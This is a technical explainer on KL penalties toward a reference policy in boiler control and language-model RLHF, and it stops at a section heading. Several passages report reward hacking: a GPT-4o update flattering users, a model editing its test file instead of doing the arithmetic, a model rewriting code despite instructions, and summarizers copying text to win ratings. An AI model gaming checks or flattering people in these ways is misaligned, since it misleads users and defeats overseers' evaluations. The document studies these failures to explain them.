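# Penalties for departing from a reference policy in plant control and language models

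## Why people want optimizers to behave in familiar ways

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system adjusts its behavior to raise a numerical score. Reference-policy regularization subtracts from that score a penalty that grows as the system departs from a familiar way of behaving. Developers of language models often use it to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself, and engineers who train controllers for power stations and chemical plants often use it to keep a controller close to what human operators did before. The mathematics is nearly the same in both fields, but the two groups adopted the penalty to guard against different dangers, and a limit that works well against one danger may do little against another.

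### A boiler and its operators

Operators of a coal-fired power station boiler watch temperatures, pressures and the composition of the flue gas, and they adjust a few valves and dampers that set how much fuel and air reach the burners. Because mixing inside a real furnace is never perfect, a boiler needs somewhat more air than the chemistry alone would require (Advanced Manufacturing Office, *Improve Your Boiler's Combustion Efficiency*). Too little air leaves fuel unburned, and too much carries heat up the stack. Operators have good reason to fear a shortage of air more than an excess, and according to U.S. Department of Energy guidance, boilers often run with more excess air than the optimum. In an industrial furnace example from the U.S. Department of Energy (2007), tests found 4.5% oxygen in the flue gas where 2.1% would have been best, and correcting it would save 24% of the fuel. A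 boiler would gain much less, because its stack gas is far cooler than that furnace's 2,400 °F exhaust. Still, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) estimate in *DeepThermal* that half a percent more combustion efficiency in a 600-megawatt unit saves over 4,000 tons of coal a year.

The operators' habits amount to a policy, a rule that gives the action taken in each situation or the probability of each possible action. "If flue-gas oxygen drops below 4%, open the air damper slightly" is part of one. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a chemical plant, where the situation might be a temperature and a concentration, and the action a coolant flow or a valve position. According to the survey, a single distillation column may have hundreds of variables describing its state, more than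 anyone could follow by eye.

A learned controller is also a policy, and training adjusts it to increase a reward, a number computed at each step. Zhan and colleagues' reward for their boilers gave combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and the reduction in nitrogen oxides a weight of 0.2. Neither term preserves the extra air that operators keep as a margin. Unless another constraint prevents it, a controller trained on this reward may move a dozen dampers together and settle at 2% oxygen in a boiler that every shift has kept at 4.5%. The boiler would then burn less coal, but at an operating point that its operators have never held by hand.

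Familiar behavior matters when an operator has to take back control of the boiler. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate the routine and leave people the cases that they could not work out how to automate. Operators therefore take over when something is probably already wrong, and they need more skill than usual after their skills have declined from disuse. Someone who could once bring the process smoothly to a new level in a few adjustments may now make it oscillate around the target. Operators also lack a sense of what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get this sense, but an operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have time to do so. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault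 by compensating for it until it is too late to correct the trend. Bainbridge concluded that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a rate that an operator can follow, even when this is not the most technically efficient way.

Only part of this argument concerns familiarity. An operator who only watches will lose manual skill just as fast under a controller that does exactly what the old shift did. At an unfamiliar operating point, the operator also lacks knowledge specific to that region, such as how quickly carbon monoxide rises at 2% oxygen or which damper to move first. Bainbridge reasoned from existing studies of process operators and pilots, and ran no trial comparing takeovers from familiar and unfamiliar controllers.

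Operators sometimes welcome surprising behavior. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that ran the cooling in Google's data centers and saved energy by using winter weather to make colder water than normal. One operator called this "amazing". But the engineers had deliberately given up some savings by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and operators could leave AI control whenever they chose.

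### Learning from the plant's records

Plant managers don't let half-trained controllers experiment on working boilers. But a plant does record its measurements and control actions in a database called a historian. Zhan and colleagues trained their controller on one to two years of these records and on a simulator fitted to them. The records came from more than 800 sensors and were resampled to one reading every 20 to 30 seconds. Learning a policy from recorded data, without trying actions on the real system, is called offline reinforcement learning.

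The simplest use of a historian is to imitate the actions it records. Behavior cloning does this by supervised learning, which adjusts a model until its outputs match known examples. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network this way, reducing the average squared difference between its action and the recorded one. A clone of the boiler's operators would keep the oxygen near 4.5%. Swazinna and colleagues expect people to trust such a clone more than any other solution, but think it is of very limited use because it does no better than the policy it copies. It can still serve as a reference policy, the familiar policy that a trained policy is kept close to.

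To do better than the operators, an optimizer must estimate what would have happened if they had acted differently. Many methods fit a value function, which predicts the total future reward after a given action in a given state. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) explains how this estimate goes wrong. Training sets the value of an action to its immediate reward plus the highest estimated value among all the actions possible at the next step. Many of those next actions never occur in the historian, so no data correct their estimates, and taking the highest one tends to select the action whose value is most overestimated. That overestimate becomes part of the training target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps.

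Suppose that ten untried damper settings are equally good, and that the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero. On average, the setting that looks best will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. With a hundred settings, the average overestimate is about 2.5 standard deviations. It grows as more settings are compared, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

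The boiler has many records around 4.5% oxygen and almost none at 1%. A model fitted to them could predict that efficiency keeps rising as oxygen falls, even past the point where the coal stops burning completely. A penalty for departing from the operators' policy keeps the controller in the range where data support the model's estimates.

### A language model and its score

A language model is also a policy. Its situation is the text so far, and its action is the next word or piece of a word, so a whole response is a long sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a training loop in which developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses, and update it to make higher-rated responses more likely. The reference policy is typically the model after fine-tuning on example responses but before this loop begins.

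Rating responses is difficult because no one can write down a formula for a good answer. Developers therefore optimize a proxy reward, the score used in training, in place of the true reward, the result they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the choices so that the difference between two scores predicts how likely a person is to prefer one response to the other. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) counts such reward models as proxies, along with scores from simple rules and from other language models.

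An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how a proxy can go wrong. By OpenAI's account, it released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. Its training had included a new reward signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI believes sometimes favor the more agreeable answer. The company believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the model, but some expert testers, who knew its usual manner, had said that it felt slightly off.

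This kind of failure is usually called reward hacking, which here means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward worse than under the reference policy. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for any case where optimizing a proxy produces behavior that diverges from the intended objective. The stricter sense comes from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. They wanted to exclude results that are mediocre but no worse than before, and scores that never had anything to do with the goal, so they require a proxy to correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. In their traffic simulator, the proxy is average vehicle speed and the true reward is a short total commute. The two correlate under ordinary driving. When the researchers trained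 a few autonomous cars to raise average speed, the correlation broke down and the true reward fell below what ordinary driving had achieved.

Replacing the reward model with a check doesn't remove the problem, because the check is still a proxy. Such a check, called a verifiable reward, might compare a final answer in mathematics with the known one or run a program against its tests. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model on arithmetic puzzles in which it had to return two files, a solution and an unchanged test. The reward came from running the solution against whatever test file the model returned, and the model stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. The size of the gap between the check and the intended goal depends on the task. *What Broke & Why* (2026) rates it as small for exact-match mathematics and large for scores of how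 a model conducts a web search.

### What the penalty guards against

In plant control, the penalty mainly guards against errors in a value estimate or a process model where there are no data, while in language models it mainly guards against errors in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish offline reinforcement learning, which suffers from gaps in the training data, from their own problem, in which the reward itself is misspecified.

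Trying the suspect action would show whether the optimizer's error comes from missing data or from a flawed measurement. If operators run the boiler at 1% oxygen for an hour, the instruments will record the lost efficiency, and adding that hour to the plant's data historian will improve the next value estimate. If the language model flatters its user, the user gives a thumbs-up, as predicted. More data of that kind only reinforces the mistake, because the mistake is in the measurement itself.

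Both halves of the distinction have exceptions. A plant's reward is also a proxy. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, point out that security of supply and wear on equipment have no direct price, so engineers must choose weights for them. And a learned reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, so it can err on unfamiliar text for lack of data, much as the boiler's value estimate does. New human judgments can correct that part of the error, as long as the judges can tell a good answer from one that is merely pleasing.

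People also want optimizers to stay close to familiar behavior so that the people around them can predict what they will do, even when a departure would cause no error. Lademann and colleagues, who work with a heating network in a research factory, warn that even a well-performing controller may run in patterns so unlike the familiar ones that operators are less willing to accept it. Programmers can have a similar problem when a model changes their code so much that they no longer recognize it, even if the code is correct. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to fix bugs, with passing tests as the reward, it rewrote programs from scratch despite instructions not to, whereas human programmers typically make small edits.

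There is little evidence that a penalty provides this predictability. Swazinna and colleagues write that closeness to a known solution "naturally facilitates trust", but their experiments ran in simulation, used a simple stopping rule in place of a human operator, and measured performance and distance from the original policy. Familiarity also depends on whose habits the plant's records capture. Durkin and colleagues study plant start-ups, which have long depended on a handful of experts who are now retiring. A controller kept close to those experts' records may be unfamiliar to the people who replace them.

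A single adjustment of the dampers can raise all of these concerns. Suppose the controller cuts the boiler's oxygen to 1.5%. The value estimate may be wrong at that setting. It may be right about efficiency, but the reward may leave out damage to the boiler tubes. Or 1.5% may be the best setting and just unfamiliar to the operators. A penalty on distance from the operators' policy discourages the move equally in all three cases, because it depends only on how far the action is from that policy. If 1.5% is the best setting, staying closer to the familiar one burns more coal than necessary.

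A penalty on distance from the reference policy doesn't guarantee that familiar behavior survives. In the puzzle task, Damani and colleagues penalized departures from the fine-tuned model at two strengths, and the rate of cheating stayed above 96%. About a tenth of the demonstrations used to fine-tune that model already contained the cheat. The model was small and the task was built to be cheated on, but the result raises doubt about whether staying close to familiar behavior is a general safety measure. It may instead be a remedy for missing data that only sometimes helps with other problems.

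## Reward minus distance: the objective both fields use

To penalize a policy for leaving familiar behavior, designers need a number for how far it has gone. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outcomes. Write p(y) for the probability of an outcome y under the trained policy and q(y) for its probability under the reference policy. The log-ratio ln(p(y)/q(y)) is positive if training has made the outcome likelier and negative if training has made it rarer. The KL divergence averages this log-ratio over outcomes drawn from the trained policy:

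KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum runs over all outcomes, and the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If training has made every outcome a policy produces ten times as likely as it was under the reference, the policy's divergence from the reference is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The objective is the average reward minus a multiple of this divergence:

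J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖q)

Here r(y) is the reward for outcome y, and β is the penalty coefficient. For a language model, y is usually a whole response to a prompt. For a plant controller, it may be a single valve setting. Moving another nat away from the reference improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than β. Developers had used this objective in RLHF for several years when Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) remarked in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the reason for the penalty was still not widely understood.

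### The best policy under the penalty

If an optimizer can choose any probabilities at all, exactly one choice maximizes the objective, and a few lines of algebra find it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has a compact version of the proof. Start by putting the reward and the penalty under one sum:

J(p) = Σ p(y) ( r(y) − β ln( p(y) / q(y) ) )

The reward r(y) is the same number as β ln(exp(r(y)/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm:

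J(p) = −β Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / ( q(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the quantities q(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to one. Call their total Z, and divide each of them by Z to get a proper distribution, t(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes:

J(p) = β ln Z − β KL(p‖t)

Z depends on the reference, the rewards and β, but not on p, so the optimizer can change only the last term. That term is zero when p equals t and lowers the objective otherwise. The best policy is therefore t, which is found by multiplying each outcome's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one. Lambert calls t the "reward-tilted reference" in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a lecture on language-model training.

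Suppose someone shows a language model a mediocre poem, and the model has three possible replies. The reference policy gives a plain critique with probability 0.70, a gentle critique with probability 0.29 and outright flattery with probability 0.01. The reward model scores these replies 1, 2 and 5, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives 1.90, 2.14 and 1.48, which add up to 5.53. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of about 0.34, 0.39 and 0.27, so flattery rises from 1% of replies to about 27%.

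The average reward rises from 1.33 to 2.46, and the divergence is 0.75 nats. Flattery is now 27 times as likely, which contributes 0.88 nats, and the gentle critique adds 0.11. The plain critique is half as likely, which subtracts 0.24. The calculation uses flattery's score of 5 whether or not flattery deserves it.

The outcome is sensitive to β, because halving β squares the factor exp(r/β):

| Policy | Plain critique | Gentle critique | Flattery | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
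|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.33 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 1.62 | 0.08 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 2.46 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 4.72 | 3.95 |

Without a penalty, the best policy flatters every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, the optimal model would always produce its single highest-scoring text. They interpret the tilted policy as Bayesian inference, in which the reference is the prior belief about what to write and exp(r/β) is the evidence that updates it.

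The penalty prevents collapse because it contains an entropy term. Minus the KL divergence equals the average of ln q(y), which favors outcomes that were likely under the reference, plus the entropy of the trained policy, which favors variety. Without the entropy term, each reply would have a fixed score of r + β ln q. With β at 1, the three scores would be 0.64, 0.76 and 0.39, and the best policy would give the gentle critique every time. If the reference is uniform, ln q(y) is the same for every outcome, so only the entropy term of the penalty affects which policy is best.

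Two outcomes with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference, because only the reward changes the probabilities. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, checked this in a small simulation with 100 actions, in which two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. A standard reinforcement learning method with any positive KL penalty kept using both groups. But the formula describes the best possible policy, and real training may not reach it. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to find paths through graphs, also with a KL penalty, it explored relatively few kinds of route until they added an explicit reward for diversity.

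If the reference policy gives an outcome zero probability, no finite reward can raise that probability. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the divergence as infinite if the trained policy gives such an outcome any probability. This rarely rules anything out for language models, because they normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability.

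### From one action to many

Over a full response, or a full shift at a boiler, the probabilities of successive actions multiply, so their logarithms add. The divergence over a sequence is therefore the sum of the average divergences at each step, and trainers can subtract β times the log-ratio from the reward at every step. Even a small divergence of 0.02 nats per word adds up to 10 nats over 500 words.

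In a plant, the next state depends partly on chance events, such as a change in coal quality. The controller can change the probabilities of its own actions but not those of chance events. Zhou and colleagues' multi-step version of the solution therefore replaces the reward in the exponent with the action's value minus the expected future penalties. In each state, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(net value/β).

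This matters for the overestimated values in offline learning. If the estimate for one damper setting is too high by 3β, that setting's odds relative to every other setting are about 20 times too high. The penalty limits the effect by starting from a small reference probability, but the odds still grow exponentially with the error.

### A valve and its operators

Valve settings vary continuously, so a bell curve is a natural model of operators' choices. Suppose that in a given situation they open a valve to 50% on average, with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points. Each additional point of opening adds 0.5 to the reward, and β is again 1. Multiplying the bell curve by exp(0.5 × opening) leaves its width unchanged and shifts its center by 0.5σ²/β, which is 2 points, so the controller opens the valve to 52% on average.

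For two normal distributions with the same spread, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ². Todorov (2009) uses this fact in *Efficient computation of optimal actions* to show that a KL cost on a continuous system is the same as the quadratic cost that control engineers have long used to penalize effort. In the valve example, the divergence is 2²/(2 × 2²), or 0.5 nats. The move adds 1 to the average reward, and the penalty subtracts half of that.

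Engineers who train plant controllers often penalize the squared distance between the controller's action and the operators' usual one. By Todorov's equality, this penalty is a KL penalty under the assumption that operators vary by the same amount in every situation. A weight of β/(2σ²) on the squared distance reproduces the KL penalty exactly for one value of σ.

The assumption matters when operators are more consistent in some situations than in others. Suppose their valve settings have a standard deviation σ of half a point near a safety limit and 4 points in another situation. With the same reward and the same β, the KL penalty lets the mean move by only an eighth of a point near the limit and by 8 points in the other situation. A fixed weight chosen to suit σ = 2 allows a move of 2 points in both. Near the safety limit, that move is four standard deviations from the usual setting, a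 KL divergence of 8 nats. Where operators vary widely, the fixed weight stops the controller after half a standard deviation, although the records contain plenty of data further out.

When a controller moves several actuators at once, the KL penalty also depends on which movements normally go together. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) weights its quadratic penalty by the inverse of a covariance matrix, which records how much each input varies and how closely the inputs vary together. Suppose boiler operators vary fuel and air with a standard deviation of 2 points each and nearly always move them together, with a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 2 points incurs a penalty of 0.53 nats, while raising fuel by 2 and cutting air by 2 incurs 10. If engineers penalize the squared distance of each actuator separately, the two moves receive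 the same penalty, although the second could leave the boiler short of air.

The KL penalty is only as informative as the variation in the records. Operators may hold a valve steady because moving it is dangerous, or because they are following an old manual and nobody ever tried anything else. The penalty is equally strict in both cases, and as σ approaches zero it rules out any change. The penalty also depends on the shape of the model fitted to the records. If one shift runs the valve at 45% and another at 55%, a single bell curve peaks at 50%, where neither shift has operated.

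The valve example also shows a pattern seen in language models. Korbak and colleagues cite RLHF experiments in which the average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference, and they say their Bayesian account doesn't yet explain this. With a bell curve and a linear reward, the relation is exact, because moving the valve twice as far doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the divergence.

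### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence isn't symmetric. In the poem example, KL(policy‖reference), the version in the objective above, is 0.75 nats. KL(reference‖policy), which averages over the reference's replies and inverts the ratio, is 0.38 nats. Researchers call the first the reverse KL and the second the forward KL.

Reverse KL penalizes a controller much more for adding new behavior than for dropping old behavior. Suppose operators take a precaution 1% of the time in some situation, and the controller never takes it but otherwise acts as they do. The reverse KL is only 0.01 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. Now suppose the controller acts like the operators half of the time, and the other half of the time takes an action they take once in a million times. The reverse KL is 6.2 nats, while the forward KL is only 0.7. A controller trained with reverse KL, the usual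 penalty, will therefore tend to avoid actions that operators almost never take, but it may drop a rare and useful precaution.

The reverse direction is more convenient in practice because developers need only generate text from the model in training and compare the probabilities that the two models give to that text. Supervised training on examples works in the forward direction, as Lambert explains, because the samples come from the data. Behavior cloning on a plant's records also works in the forward direction when it fits a full probability distribution. A cloned reference therefore tends to give some probability to everything that operators did, including their rare habits and mistakes, and the penalized training that follows can narrow that distribution. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives training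 rules for both directions, so developers don't have to use the reverse penalty.

### Penalties, caps and moving references

A penalty discourages distance from the reference policy but sets no maximum, so the policy moves further as a score rises, even if the score is mistaken. Suppose the reward model scores flattery at 10 instead of 5. With β still at 1, flattery rises from 1% of replies under the reference policy to 98%, a distance of 4.4 nats.

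With a hard cap, designers instead set a maximum distance in nats, and the optimizer finds the policy with the highest reward within it. The solution is again a tilted reference, but β is now whatever value makes the policy's distance equal the cap. With a cap of 0.75 nats and flattery scored at 10, the effective β rises to about 2.3 and flattery makes up 29% of replies, only slightly more than the 27% at a score of 5. Some developers get an intermediate result by adjusting β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

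A trust region limits how far the policy moves in each update, not how far it moves over the whole of training. The policy must stay close to its version from the previous round, so the reference moves too. This protects training from sudden, destructive changes, but it doesn't keep the policy near its starting point. If the valve controller takes its new policy as the reference after each round, the mean moves from 50% to 52% in the first round and reaches 70% after ten. Each round's policy is within 0.5 nats of the one before, but the final policy is 50 nats from what operators did.

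Under the tilting formula, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so two rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5. In the poem example, replacing the reference once raises flattery from 27% of replies to 91%. With enough rounds, the policy approaches the one that training with no penalty would produce.

Penalizing distance from either kind of reference is called KL regularization, and some methods combine the two. Zhang and colleagues update their reference model periodically so that the policy can move far from its starting point while each stretch of training remains stable. Periodic updates suit a developer who trusts the reward and fears only unstable training, but an operator who wants the valve to stay near 50% needs a fixed reference.

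### Where the objective came from

Control theorists adopted the KL term because it made hard problems easier to solve, not because of concerns about operators' trust or faulty rewards. Choosing the best action usually means searching over all the actions in every state. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov let the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly and penalized their KL divergence from the "passive dynamics", the way the system would behave if left alone. The best probabilities then have a closed form, the passive probabilities reweighted by the value of each next state, and the equation for those values becomes linear after an exponential transformation.

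Todorov's 2009 article illustrates the trade-off with a coin. Heads carries a penalty of 1 and tails carries none. The controller can bias the coin by any amount, but the KL divergence from a fair coin is added to the penalty. The expected total is lowest when the coin comes up heads 27% of the time, because making heads any rarer would increase the divergence by more than it would reduce the expected penalty for heads. Todorov also used the method to approximate shortest paths through a map of 190,914 internet routers, about five times faster than conventional dynamic programming.

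Kappen had reached a related result for continuous systems in 2005. His *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* showed that the solution to a class of control problems is an average over random paths, where the system's noise plays the role of temperature in physics. Kappen, Gómez and Opper later brought the two lines of work together under the name KL control. *Optimal Control Costs of Brain State Transitions in Linear Stochastic Systems* traces the link between KL divergence and quadratic control cost back to Erwin Schrödinger's question about the most probable path of moving particles. According to *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), robotics researchers later took up Kappen's method, and one group used it on a walking robot dog.

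In all of this work the reference was an uncontrolled system, such as a fair coin or a drifting particle. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) instead used a model of recorded behavior. They trained a neural network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the reference, and trained another copy to follow rules of music theory while staying close to the frozen one. In the original network's melodies, 63% of notes were in excessively repeated stretches. For the retrained copy, that figure was close to zero, and listeners in an online study rated its melodies as significantly more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone drifted so far that the frozen copy assigned its notes about the same probability as random ones.

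In the same paper, Jaques and colleagues applied the method to strings of characters that represent drug-like molecules. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42, even though that score was part of the reward. The model had turned to simple molecules with a lot of carbon. The researchers attribute this partly to the reference itself, which gave carbon a high probability, so the penalty could do little to prevent the shortcut.

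Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, combined this method with offline reinforcement learning. They reported that nobody had used KL control for this purpose before. They collected 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots, and trained new chatbots on these records without further conversation. The reward combined signs of enjoyment in the person's replies, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer messages, with a bonus for asking questions. At each step the model chose among 20,000 words, most of which never appeared in that context in the records, so its value estimates had the same weakness as those of a controller trained on a plant's historian.

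Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn, always used the maximum length of 30 words or word pieces, and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote plausible English that was more polite and cheerful than before. People rated the chatbots on five seven-point scales. The penalized chatbots totaled about 14 to 15 points out of 35, and the others 11 to 12. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from correcting value estimates and how much from preventing exploitation of the reward, because the unpenalized chatbot had both problems. People also reacted more positively to the penalized chatbots than to the reference model, but didn't rate their quality any higher. Jaques and colleagues believe this was because their rewards didn't fully capture what makes a conversation good.

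## How the penalty is used in language-model training

Jaques and colleagues trained their chatbots on past conversations. In the same year, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, adopted the Jaques group's KL penalty for RLHF, but their model wrote new text throughout training. They used the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. In some tasks the raters judged only style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

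### One training step

Each training step begins with a prompt. The model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the training program records the probability the model gave each token. The reward model scores the finished answer. The program then uses the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model, only to compute the probability it would have given each of the same tokens.

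Suppose the model reads the mediocre poem from the earlier example and answers "What a masterpiece", counted here as three tokens. The model gave these tokens probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.20, and the reference policy gave them 0.10, 0.80 and 0.02. The log-ratios are 1.10, 0 and 2.30, which add up to 3.40. If the reward model scores the answer at 5 and β is 1, the reward after the penalty is 5 − 3.40 = 1.60.

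The program compares this penalized reward with those of other answers, often to the same prompt. If those average 1.9, "What a masterpiece" is 0.3 below average, and the update makes it slightly less likely, even if its raw score was the highest. Training settles when every answer has the same penalized reward. At the best policy for the poem with β at 1, the plain critique, the gentle critique and the flattery each have a penalized reward of 1.71.

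### Estimating the divergence

The KL divergence is a sum over every possible answer. Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 that chose each token from a vocabulary of 50,257, and their style tasks used continuations of 24 tokens, so there were about 10¹¹³ possible continuations. Training programs therefore estimate the divergence from the few answers they sample.

The simplest estimate of the divergence, called k1, is the log-ratio ln(p/q), where p is the sampled answer's probability under the policy and q is its probability under the reference. k1 is right on average but noisy. At the best policy for the poem, it is 3.29 for flattery and −0.71 for the plain critique, although a divergence can never be negative. A popular alternative, k3, equals q/p − 1 − ln(q/p). It is never negative and usually varies less. For the poem, both estimates average 0.75 nats.

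Developers can subtract an estimate from the reward, as in the step above, or add it to the loss, the function whose slope the program follows downhill. The choice matters because the software that computes slopes treats the sampled answers as fixed and doesn't account for how changing the policy changes which answers come up. If developers add k1 to the loss, the penalty's slope averages exactly zero, so the penalty adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference.

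Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and tried each estimate in each position:

| Estimate | Position | Average push on the policy | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
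| k3 | Loss | Wrong, resembles a forward KL penalty | Stable but less accurate |

GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek's models made popular, puts k3 in the loss. With β at 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 61.3% on a standard set of mathematics problems with this version and 64.0% with k1 in the reward. On college biology, which was not part of the training, the scores were 52.5% and 64.7%. For the other model, the larger gains were in mathematics.

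Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, calculated how strongly GRPO's version of the penalty pushes against an answer. The correct push is proportional to the answer's log-ratio, ln(p/q). With k3 in the loss, the push is 1 − q/p, which never exceeds 1 however much likelier the answer has become. For the flattery in the poem example, it is 0.96 instead of 3.29. For an answer that has become 100 times rarer than under the reference, the push is far too strong, at −99 instead of −4.6. GRPO's version therefore resists new behavior weakly and the loss of old behavior strongly, which is roughly the opposite of what the reverse KL penalty in the stated objective should do.

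The errors have simple remedies. Liu and colleagues prove that half the squared log-ratio, used as a loss, gives the correct gradient on average. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gets the same result by multiplying k3 by the ratio of the policy to a frozen copy of itself, which equals one but has a nonzero gradient. Both proofs assume that the current policy wrote the samples. If an older version wrote them, the program must also reweight them, and Liu and colleagues found that common implementations omit this step. Shah and colleagues note that the errors have spread into widely used software libraries. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be applying quite different penalties, and a failed run may be little evidence about the penalty in the textbook formula.

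### Steering β toward a target

Even a correct penalty doesn't fix how far a model will move. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a feedback rule adjust β:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

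new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a target of 10 nats, a measured divergence of 11 nats raises β by 1%. One update can change β by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues call the rule a proportional controller because the correction is proportional to the error. Plant engineers use such controllers to hold temperatures and flows steady. In this rule the corrections also accumulate, so β keeps changing until the divergence reaches the target.

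"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a target KL divergence of 10 nats for cheerful continuations of book passages and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones. Raters preferred text from the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original model's text 86% of the time. Lambert reports that developers later went back to a small fixed penalty coefficient β or to none, and that one popular library no longer includes its adaptive controller.

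### Natural text and safe text

When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The penalty prevented this kind of gibberish, but an accident during the same project showed that it did not prevent much else.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever raters liked least. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. (Presumably the two flips canceled for the penalty, because the first would have rewarded the model for departing from the reference policy and the second would have reversed that.) The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote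 only that, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They later suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line.

The penalty worked as intended throughout this run, because a reference trained on web pages and novels gives fluent explicit text a much higher probability than gibberish. If the reference wrote an explicit passage once in 1,000 continuations, a model that wrote only explicit passages, in the same proportions as the reference, would have a KL divergence from it of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. That is less than the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for cheerful text.

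In a milder failure from the same project, which involved no bug, models trained to summarize news articles and Reddit posts learned to copy. The researchers fixed β at 0.1 for the articles and 0.03 for the posts. Sentences copied whole from the source made up 98% of the sentences in the news summaries and 71% of those in the Reddit summaries. Raters still preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people, 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers suspect that raters checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Copying kept the summaries truthful. The researchers judged 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the original model. But copying wasn't the skill they had hoped to teach, and the penalty for unnatural text did little to discourage it because copied sentences are natural text.

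### How the true score changes with distance

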